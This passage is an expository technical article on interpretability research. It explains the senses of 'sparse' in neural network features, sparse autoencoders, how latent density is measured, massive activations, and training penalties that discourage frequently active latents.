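# Dense and Sparse Structure in Neural Network Representations

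## What it means for features to be sparse

Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Many of its current tools assume that a network describes each input using a few properties from a very large set, so that any single property is absent nearly all of the time. Researchers call such a description sparse, and they call a signal dense if it is present on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports both sparse and dense signals in a language model, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both in an image model. How much these findings challenge the assumption depends on what "sparse" means, and the word covers at least three different claims.

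### Features as directions

A network takes its input as tokens, which are fragments of text or patches of an image. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector of most interest is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. This vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

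Single entries of an activation vector tend to respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and much later work follows this approach. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ over the features present. The famous (and contested) example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is less agreement on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they conceded that this is slightly circular.

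A network can store many more features than it has dimensions if the features are directions rather than single entries. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Storing features this way is called superposition. It causes interference because the directions overlap slightly, so one active feature looks like faint activity in many others.

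Fel and colleagues put these ideas into a formal definition, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. An activation vector $a$ with $d$ entries satisfies it if $a = zD$, where $D$ is a dictionary of $c$ directions and $z$ is a list of $c$ coefficients, one per direction, under three conditions:

- Overcompleteness: $c \gg d$, so the dictionary has far more directions than the space has dimensions.
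- Near-orthogonality: every direction has length one, and the overlap $|D_i D_j^\top|$ between any two of them is at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- Sparsity: at most $k$ of the coefficients in $z$ differ from zero, with $k \ll c$.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses "linear representation hypothesis" for a weaker claim, only that networks represent concepts as directions. In that paper, the superposition hypothesis adds that these directions are almost orthogonal and outnumber the dimensions. A feature that is active on every input may count against a sparsity condition, but it is not evidence against features being directions.

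### Why interference demands sparsity

The sparsity condition matters because the noise in reading one feature grows with the number of other features active at the same time. Suppose each feature has a random unit direction in $d$ dimensions, so the dot product of any two directions has mean zero and variance $1/d$. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If the feature is present at strength 1, it contributes 1 to the reading. Each of the $s$ other active features, also at strength 1, adds its random overlap with that direction. These overlaps are independent, so their variances add, and the noise has variance $s/d$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{s/d}$.

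For $d = 2{,}304$ the noise is 0.21 when 100 other features are active and 0.93 when 2,000 are. In the second case it is nearly as large as the signal. To see what that does in practice, suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features and a simple rule that counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds one half. Treating the noise as normally distributed gives these figures:

| Features active at once | Standard deviation of the noise | Absent features that the rule counts as present |
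|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | about 6 |
| 100 | 0.21 | about 130 |
| 500 | 0.47 | about 2,250 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | about 4,250 |

Trained networks can do better than this because their directions need not be random. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, though it increases misses. Even so, the scheme works only when the number of features active at the same time, $s$, is limited.

The rarity of individual features also matters because it limits one kind of interference between overlapping features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. In alternating interference, one feature is active and the other is not, but the overlap makes the inactive one look faintly active. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and each distorts the reading of the other. For independent features that each occur with probability $p$, the chance of simultaneous interference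 is proportional to $p^2$, while the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to $p$. The harm relative to the benefit is therefore proportional to $p$, and it becomes negligible for rare, uncorrelated features. The same paper reports that toy networks learn representations that allow a good deal of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference.

### Dense features in the 2022 toy model

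Elhage and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial inputs with $n$ features. Each feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed these inputs into $m < n$ dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then reconstructed them as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss weighted errors on important features more heavily.

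For the version without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. In the linear network it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance, though only on sparse inputs. When a single feature is active, an overlap that pushes another reading below zero costs nothing, since the ReLU erases it, and a negative bias $b$ can erase small positive overlaps as well. When many features are active, the overlaps compound and the active features get distorted too.

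When features were fully dense ($S = 0$), the network behaved essentially like principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for summarising data by the few directions along which it varies most. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, it gave each of the 5 most important features its own perpendicular dimension and dropped the other 15, for which it could only output their average value. Greater sparsity let the network store more features than it had dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, it stored only two features when they were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, with two pointing in opposite directions along each of two lines, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

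Elhage and colleagues also gave the network three pairs of correlated features, where the two features in each pair always appeared together. At densities below about 5%, the network represented all six features separately. As density rose, it merged one pair after another into a single direction, the pair's principal component. Above roughly 50%, the solution amounted to PCA.

These experiments made every feature dense at once, so they don't show that dense features and superposition exclude each other. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to networks that mix dense and sparse features. It started with five equally rare features arranged in a pentagon and made just one of them more frequent. The other four directions moved away from the frequent one, giving it more space, but superposition survived. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theoretical treatment,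 likewise concludes that dense features tend to receive cleaner directions and that rare ones are easier to pack together. If anything, the toy model suggests that a mixed network will have a few frequent features with nearly private directions alongside many rare ones.

Elhage and colleagues built sparsity into their toy model's data because many properties of the world seemed rare to them (most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example). They called it very unclear what to generalise from small ReLU networks to real ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still use the toy model to control the amount of superposition by varying sparsity.

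### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody knows the features beforehand. The usual way to look for them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activation vectors collected from the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list,

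$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The hope is that latents match features, but nothing guarantees it. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, usually together with a penalty $\lambda\,S(f)$ that grows as the list becomes less sparse. The number of latents active on a token goes by the name L0. SAEs differ mainly in the activation function $\sigma$, which decides which latents count as active:

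- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. Because L0 gives training no gradient to follow, the penalty is the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which has the side effect of shrinking the activations of latents that ought to be on.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the others, so L0 is a setting and needs no penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced it for image data, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.
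- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. Only the average is then fixed: in their tests some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes everything below it and leaves everything above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

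The resulting codes are very sparse. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Fel and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,000 directions, with 8 active per token.

None of this shows that the networks themselves are sparse, since an SAE has to produce a sparse code for any input. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly and reveal no structure. Real dictionaries also leave some of the activations unexplained. Those of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance, and that of Fel and colleagues for over 88%. Gao and colleagues also found that their error curves fit better when they included a floor that larger dictionaries would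 not remove. They thought this floor might reflect other kinds of structure in the activations, or noise.

These training objectives limit how many latents are active on each token, but not how evenly activity is spread across the dictionary. Using the same latent on every token counts no more toward that limit than using a different rare latent on each one. How often each latent is active therefore depends on the activations and on how the SAE fits them.

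### Three claims under one word

The three senses of "sparse" are easiest to distinguish in matrix form. The activation vectors of many tokens form a matrix $A$, with one row per token and one column per neuron. The SAE approximates this matrix as $A \approx ZD$, where $Z$ has one row per token and one column per dictionary entry.

Neuron sparsity describes $A$ and means that few neurons are active on a given input. Sparsity per input describes the rows of $Z$ and means that few dictionary entries are active on each token. Sparsity per feature describes the columns of $Z$ and means that each dictionary entry is active on few tokens. A dictionary entry's density is the share of tokens on which it is active.

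Neuron sparsity can fail while the other two hold. A single active feature makes all 2,304 coordinates non-zero if its direction has a non-zero value in each of them. Fel and colleagues used the Hoyer score to measure how concentrated their dictionary directions are. The score is 1 for a direction that lies along a single neuron and about 0.2 for a random one, and their directions scored only slightly above random. A sparse code can therefore coexist with densely active neurons, as one would expect under superposition.

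Fel and colleagues' definition requires sparsity per input, which is also what SAEs control and what $s$ represents in the interference calculation. Sparsity per feature doesn't guarantee it. If 10,000 features are each active on 1% of tokens, an average token has about 100 active features, and the calculated interference is tolerable. With 200,000 equally rare features, an average token has 2,000 active features, and the noise rises to 0.93.

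Sparsity per input does not imply sparsity per feature. For example, a dictionary might have 16,384 features with 100 active on each token, 10 of which are the same every time. Every row of $Z$ still has 100 non-zero entries, so the sparsity condition holds with the same $k$. But the columns for those 10 features have no zeros, so not every feature is active on few inputs. The other 16,374 features fill the remaining 90 places and are active on about 0.5% of tokens on average.

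Interference barely changes when ten of the 100 active features are constant. If the network reserves 10 perpendicular dimensions for them, the 90 rare features share the remaining 2,294, and the noise is $\sqrt{90/2294}$, or 0.20, compared with 0.21 when all 100 directions are random. A much larger dense part would increase the noise more, though gradually. With 500 reserved dimensions and 100 rare features active beside them, the noise among the rare ones is 0.24, but 600 entries are now active per token, and "a few features at a time" is no longer a fair description. The dense part is small in DINOv2, the Meta image model that Fel and colleagues studied, where 3 of the 32,000 dictionary entries are active across the whole dataset.

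This is the sense in which Fel and colleagues call representations "partly dense rather than strictly sparse". They describe a mixture, in which a small set of always-active features coexists with a much larger set of selective ones. One can write it as

$$x \;\approx\; b \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j(x)\,u_j \;+\; \sum_{i \in T(x)} z_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $m$ directions $u_j$ carry a signal on most tokens, and the set $T(x)$ of rare features changes from token to token and stays small. The strengths $a_j(x)$ have to vary, because a feature with the same strength on every token would simply disappear into $b$. Position is a natural candidate. As Sun and colleagues note, how far a token is into its sentence always bears on what comes next, so a model has reason to keep that information in every activation vector.

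The formula is a claim about the network, but how often a latent is active is a property of the SAE, so a latent can be active on a large share of tokens even when its feature is rare. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a case in which the encoder's value for a latent is low when the feature is absent, but not always below zero. A plain ReLU's threshold of zero is too low to remove these small positive values, so the latent is also active on many tokens where the feature is absent.

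## How density is measured

To measure density, researchers run the model on a large body of text, pass every activation vector through the SAE and count how often each latent is active. For latent $i$ and tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the density, or firing frequency, is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0],$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the latent is active on token $t$ and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the text, since a latent for programming syntax will be active more often on code than on novels. Rare latents also need a lot of text. Sun and colleagues used 100 million tokens for the SAEs they trained themselves. In a sample of that size, a latent with a density of one in a million is active about 100 times.

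### The histogram and the 0.1 threshold

Densities within one dictionary can differ by several powers of ten, so the usual plot is a histogram of $\log_{10} p_i$. Nearly all latents would fall into the first bar on a linear axis. The logarithmic axis spreads out the rare latents and shows the dense ones as a tail or a small bump at the right-hand edge. Latents that are never active in the sample need a separate count, because their density is zero and zero has no logarithm. The histogram counts each latent once, whether it is active on half of all tokens or on only ten tokens, so the dense part looks smaller than its share of the activity.

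The threshold of 0.1 is a convention. Sun and colleagues use it by default, but they also count latents above 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, and they prefer 0.2 for comparing layers because the pattern is clearer there. The choice of threshold can change a result. In the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents above 0.05 and 0.1 jumps at some layers, with no similar jumps at 0.2 or 0.3. Sun and colleagues also list seven dense latents that each promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter. Their densities range from 0.11 to 0.16, so none of them would count as dense at a threshold of 0.2.

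### Average L0 is the sum of the densities

Averaging the number of active latents over all tokens and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$\overline{L_0} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0] = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0] = \sum_i p_i.$$

The average number of latents active on an input is the sum of their individual activation frequencies, however strongly the latents are correlated. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses a toy model with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so on average two are active at once.

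In a large dictionary, a few dense latents can make up a large share of the active latents. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 80, and 40 of the latents have a density of 0.4. Those 40 are only 0.24% of the dictionary, but on average they account for $40 \times 0.4 = 16$ of the 80 active latents, or 20%. The other 16,344 latents account for the remaining 64, so their average density is 0.39%.

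The densities of an SAE's latents sum to its L0, which limits how many latents can be dense. With an L0 of 80, at most 800 latents can have a density of 0.1 or more, even if no other latents ever activate.

### Counting strength as well as frequency

Density doesn't measure how strongly a latent activates when it fires. The simplest measure to add is the mean activation when active, $m_i = E[f_i \mid f_i > 0]$, which Fel and colleagues plot against firing counts for DINOv2. If the decoder directions differ in length, comparing latents requires multiplying each $m_i$ by the length of that latent's decoder direction.

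Another measure is the share of the reconstructed variance, meaning how much of the variation in $\hat{x}$ comes from one latent. If $v_i$ is the variance of a latent's activation on the tokens where it is active, its variance over all tokens is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_i) = p_i v_i + p_i(1-p_i)\,m_i^2.$$

When latents are uncorrelated and their directions are perpendicular, dividing this by the total over all latents gives the share. In general the latents overlap, and the share becomes

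$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)\; d_i \cdot d_j}{\sum_{k,j} \mathrm{Cov}(f_k, f_j)\; d_k \cdot d_j},$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. These shares add up to one, though a latent that mostly cancels others can have a negative share.

If we ignore overlaps and give every latent in the same dictionary a strength of 1 whenever it is active, the forty dense latents supply 13% of the variance while filling 20% of the places. If the rare latents are three times as strong, the dense latents' share of the variance drops to 1.6%. A latent that is active at the same strength on every token contributes no variance, although it fills a place each time.

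### Hoyer score, kurtosis and participation ratio

Firing frequency only makes sense for signals that are exactly zero part of the time. This is true of SAE latents but usually not of neurons or projections onto a direction. Three other measures don't need a cut-off.

The Hoyer score compares two ways of adding up the entries of a vector $v$ with $n$ entries:

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

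where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|v\|_2$ is the ordinary length. The vector $(1,0,0,0)$ scores 1, $(1,1,0,0)$ scores 0.59 and $(1,1,1,1)$ scores 0. A long vector of random Gaussian entries scores about $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.2, so a score of 0.2 is no sign of sparsity.

The score measures neuron sparsity when applied to an activation vector, sparsity per input when applied to one token's list of latent activations, and sparsity per feature when applied to one latent's activations across many tokens. For example, a token with 80 equally active latents out of 16,384 has a per-input score of 0.94. The scores that Fel and colleagues reported are for dictionary directions, so they don't measure how often anything is active.

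Kurtosis measures how much of a signal's variation comes from rare, large deviations. For a signal $y$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across tokens,

$$\kappa = \frac{E[(y-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

A Gaussian signal has a kurtosis of 3. Used on one signal across tokens, a high value suggests sparsity per feature. For a signal that equals 1 on a share $p$ of tokens and 0 elsewhere, $\kappa = 1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, while the Hoyer score is close to $1-\sqrt{p}$:

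| Density of the on-off signal | Hoyer score | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 998 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 8.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 98 |

The last row shows a weakness of kurtosis. A signal that is absent on 1% of tokens gets the same value as one that is present on 1%, because kurtosis depends only on distance from the mean.

A kurtosis near 3 is also ambiguous. Suppose 100 independent on-off signals, each with a density of 1%, contribute equally to one neuron. Each signal has a kurtosis of 98, but their sum has a kurtosis of about 3.95, so the neuron looks nearly Gaussian even though each signal is rarely on. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are likewise noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they call distinguishing these mixtures from genuinely dense features an open challenge.

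The participation ratio is an effective number of dimensions. If $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the activations along their principal components, then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 4 for variances of $(1,1,1,1)$, 1.6 for $(3,1,0,0)$ and 1 for $(4,0,0,0)$. When computed on activation vectors, it does not measure any of the three senses of "sparse". For example, it is 100 for 100 independent rare features of equal strength along perpendicular directions, and also for 100 Gaussian signals that are present on every token. The ratio is useful for describing the size of a dense subspace once other evidence shows that the subspace is dense.

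With the densities $p_i$ in place of the variances, the formula can also measure how evenly activity is spread across a dictionary's latents, which makes it relevant to sparsity per feature. In the example with forty dense latents, it gives about 960, compared with 16,384 if all latents were active equally often.

### How the SAE shapes the densities

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that whoever trains an SAE has to choose its average L0, so L0 is not evidence about how sparse the network is. That choice also fixes the total of the densities, since they add up to L0.

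Training an SAE with the wrong L0 can change what its latents represent. In a five-feature toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made one feature positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, the true value, recovered all five. They initialised a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Each of its latents for the other four features mixed in part of the shared feature. In a larger toy model with a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Training to reduce reconstruction error at that L0 therefore favours an incorrect dictionary. Mixing did the most damage to the latents for frequent features, which matter most in a study of density.

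Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy models. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rises steeply once L0 falls below about 200. Simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that L0, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 under 100. This is decent evidence against very low L0, but it doesn't establish how many features the networks use. For one Gemma layer, the similarity barely changes over a wide range of L0, and the toy models assume that activations are sums of sparse features. In the toy model, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the true value across a wide range of penalty weights, which may be the most suggestive result. If the same happened in language models, such a plateau would be more informative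 than any single L0.

An SAE can also make a dense signal look sparser by splitting it. Latents can't be negative, so a signal that takes both positive and negative values along one direction needs two latents, one for each sign. If the signal is symmetric about zero and always present, each latent has a density of at most 0.5, and a threshold lowers this further. For a Gaussian signal and a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, each latent is active on 6.7% of tokens, so neither counts as dense at a cutoff of 0.1. Sun and colleagues detect these antipodal pairs with a score that measures how opposed the two latents' encoder and decoder weights are. When they test whether a latent tracks position, they ignore the threshold and use the projection of the residual stream onto the latent's direction.

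*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) defines a feature's density as the probability that it is non-zero anywhere in its subspace. It reports that SAEs can slightly lower their loss by tiling a multidimensional feature with many sparser latents. If ten latents divide a circular feature equally, each latent has a tenth of the feature's density.

Published activation frequencies may be measured over different units, such as tokens or images. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), a study of an image model that detects manipulated pictures, defines activation frequency as a share of images. In DINOv2, which has 261 tokens per image, a latent active on 1% of tokens would appear in 93% of images if those tokens were scattered independently, but in only 10% if they came in groups of 26.

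### Dense signals without preferred axes

An SAE cannot identify the right directions for some dense signals. Suppose the activations within a subspace of $k$ dimensions follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. The probability of a point then depends only on its distance from the centre, so rotation leaves the distribution unchanged and every direction has a kurtosis of 3. In two dimensions, an SAE could use four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. Rotating all four by 45 degrees would change neither their densities nor the reconstruction error.

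Kurtosis can identify the axes of sparse signals. If two independent on-off signals, each with a density of 1%, lie along perpendicular directions, the kurtosis is 98 along each of those directions and about 50 halfway between them. A method that looks for the highest kurtosis will therefore find the original pair.

When the variances are unequal, PCA returns a definite set of axes, ordered by variance, but these need not be the variables the network uses. If the covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, one can write the activations as $x = \Sigma^{1/2} R\,g$, where $g$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian signals and $R$ is any rotation. Each choice of $R$ gives a different set of independent signals that produce exactly the same data.

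Sun and colleagues note that dense latents in real SAEs are active together so often that they may span the true dense directions without aligning with them, since a linear combination reconstructs the activations just as well. Comparing whole subspaces is then safer, and they do this with principal angles, which are near 0° when two subspaces largely coincide and near 90° when they have little in common. Identifying a single axis within a subspace requires other evidence, such as a correlation with token position or a change in the output when researchers alter the activations along that axis. Real dense signals may not be Gaussian, and any departure from that shape could also help to identify the axes.

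### Offsets and outliers

Activation vectors usually have a mean far from zero, and this constant offset can dominate a measurement. Suppose the activations vary with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions around an offset of length 30. If the mean is subtracted first, the participation ratio is 100. If it isn't, the mean square is 901 in the offset direction and 1 in each of the others, and the participation ratio is only 1.2. The offset also distorts the Hoyer score, because adding a constant to a rare signal makes it look like a signal that is always present.

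An SAE's decoder bias can absorb the offset. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead subtracts the mean before training, so that latents describe variation around it. A bias does not always seem to be enough. Sun and colleagues found a group of very frequent latents whose directions align with the decoder's bias. These latents may be adjusting the size of the offset from token to token, in which case we can learn little about any separate feature from their high density.

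Outlier dimensions are single coordinates with unusually large values across many tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a few coordinates with large means and high variance dominate the cosine similarity between activation vectors. It describes a remedy, which is to subtract the mean and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This rescaling gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as those that vary a lot. If four uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.7 before rescaling and 4 after it. The first figure is right for questions about the network's actual variance, and the second for questions about how many coordinates vary independently. A harsher remedy is to remove the top principal components, but this could also delete the dense signals under study.

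Massive activations are rarer and far larger than outliers that affect a whole coordinate, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as distinct. Massive activations occur in a few coordinates on a few tokens, typically the first token of a text. By a common criterion, an activation is massive if its value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude for the same token. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found activations that meet this criterion in 20 of 24 recent open models. The largest value varied by nearly four orders of magnitude across models and reached about 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, where many SAEs are applied.

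These values carry little information about the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks that add a huge value to the residual stream. The value persists until one or a few late blocks add its opposite. Between those blocks, the affected tokens have nearly constant representations, which Sun and colleagues liken to extra model parameters.

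A single token with a massive activation can dominate the variance of a whole text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that if the first token's vector has squared length $M$ and the others have a combined squared length $R$, at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length lies along one direction. If the first vector in a 1,000-token text is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 91%, so the participation ratio is at most 1.21. They also measured the entropy of the spectrum, which falls as the variance concentrates in fewer directions. When they removed the contribution that creates the first token's massive activation in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

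Massive activations can also make dense signals look sparse. If a coordinate is Gaussian on 99.9% of tokens and equals 100 standard deviations on the rest, its kurtosis is about 825. An activation vector with 2,304 Gaussian entries has a Hoyer score of 0.2, but replacing one entry with a value of 1,000 raises it to 0.96. Firing frequencies are more robust, since one token in a thousand hardly affects a count. Even so, such tokens can strongly influence the training of an SAE without normalisation, because a vector 100 times as long has 10,000 times the squared length.

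Centring and rescaling barely help with this problem. Subtracting the mean over 1,000 tokens removes only a thousandth of the spike, and dividing a signal by its standard deviation doesn't change its kurtosis. Leaving out the affected tokens before computing the mean and standard deviation works better.

Researchers still disagree about why massive activations arise. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that removing them from a trained model can reduce its quality, but also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that developed none of the usual outliers when its developers replaced the standard optimiser. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without harming language modelling. Trained models may come to rely on massive activations that a different training recipe would have avoided. But when *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*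 (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate protected channel for their answers, the outlier formed again inside it, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) say the causes and consequences are not yet well understood, and report that massive activations grow during pretraining in step with the model's resistance to small, deliberately misleading changes to its token embeddings. Until the causes are clearer, a difference in participation ratio or kurtosis between two models may reflect their normalisation or optimiser more than how densely they represent features.

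## Training sparse autoencoders to avoid frequently active latents

Dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, became a practical concern in 2024. New SAE designs reconstructed activations better than older ones but produced more of these latents, many of which had no obvious meaning. Some researchers suspected a fault in training and looked for a way to fix it.

### Frequent latents in the 2024 comparisons

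The older design, often called the vanilla SAE, combines ReLU with an L1 penalty. The newer designs are TopK, JumpReLU and the Gated SAE. In the Gated SAE, a separate gate in the encoder determines whether a latent is active, but training still uses an L1 penalty.

In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with vanilla ones. They confirmed that the newer designs gave lower reconstruction error for the same L0, and they counted the latents above two densities:

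| SAE | L0 | Latents with density above 1% | Latents with density above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, K = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Vanilla | 38 | 13 | 360 |

With K = 20, the TopK SAE had 54 latents that were active on more than 1% of tokens. The Gated SAE had only 8, despite having nearly twice as many latents active per token. Cunningham and Conerly say that both TopK and Gated SAEs have a larger number of dense latents than the vanilla SAE. For the Gated SAE, this is true at the 0.1% threshold but not at 1%.

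Cunningham and Conerly describe the latents active more than 10% of the time only in words. A TopK run with K = 100 had dozens of them, largely uninterpretable, and some runs with higher K had several latents active between 20% and 50% of the time with no clear explanation. Dense latents looked much less troubling at a low L0, where the newer designs also reconstruct well, so Cunningham and Conerly recommended training sparser SAEs. Anthropic had earlier abandoned a penalty based on the tanh function because the latents were harder to interpret. That penalty had also produced dense latents, which Cunningham and Conerly now thought might be less pathological than they had seemed.

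Rajamanoharan and colleagues made a similar comparison on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three depths. They measured densities on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents with densities above 10% than Gated SAEs, though JumpReLU SAEs never had notably more than TopK SAEs. The difference mostly disappeared in the sparsest SAEs. At a threshold of 1%, the order was less clear, and Gated SAEs with a high L0 sometimes had more latents above the threshold than JumpReLU SAEs. As in the Anthropic comparison, the most frequent latents tended to be less interpretable, and interpretability improved as the SAEs became sparser.

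Both groups also found that the designs were about equally interpretable on average. Cunningham and Conerly scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, and saw no clear difference. In the study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five raters judged 405 latents, with similar results for all three designs. But these averages provide almost no evidence about dense latents, because the samples would rarely have included any. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that fewer than 0.06% of latents were active more than 10% of the time, even in the SAEs with the highest L0. That is at most 78 in a dictionary of 131,072, so a random sample of 405 would contain a dense latent less than a quarter of the time.

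The training loss seems to matter, because a Gated SAE with shared encoder weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE but is trained with a different penalty on activity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a further change to the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of dense latents. They warned that this might also remove JumpReLU's advantage in reconstruction, since Gated SAEs might already be close to the best reconstruction an SAE can achieve without dense latents.

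### A penalty that depends on frequency

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried such a change. Average L0 is the sum of the latents' densities, so an ordinary L0 penalty with weight $\lambda$ adds an average of $0.5\lambda$ per token to the loss for one latent with a density of 0.5, and the same amount for fifty latents with a density of 0.01 each ($50 \times 0.01\lambda = 0.5\lambda$). The constraint in a TopK SAE doesn't favor either arrangement, because K fixes only the number of active latents. In both designs, the choice between the arrangements depends on reconstruction error, so a dense latent remains if it reduces that error enough.

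Smith and colleagues kept the L0 term and added a second term proportional to the mean squared frequency. We can write the resulting penalty as

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{\nu}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$ in the current batch and $\nu$ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to frequency for latents well below $\nu$, and with the square of the frequency for latents well above it. For the same two arrangements it gives these values, in units of $\lambda$:

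| Penalty | One latent at 0.5 | Fifty latents at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With frequency term, $\nu = 0.1$ | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| With frequency term, $\nu = 0.01$ | 25.5 | 1.0 |

With $\nu = 0.1$, the penalty on the single dense latent is more than five times the total penalty on the fifty rare ones. In the matrix $Z$ of latent activations, the L0 penalty limits the number of nonzero entries in the rows, and the new term acts on the columns as well.

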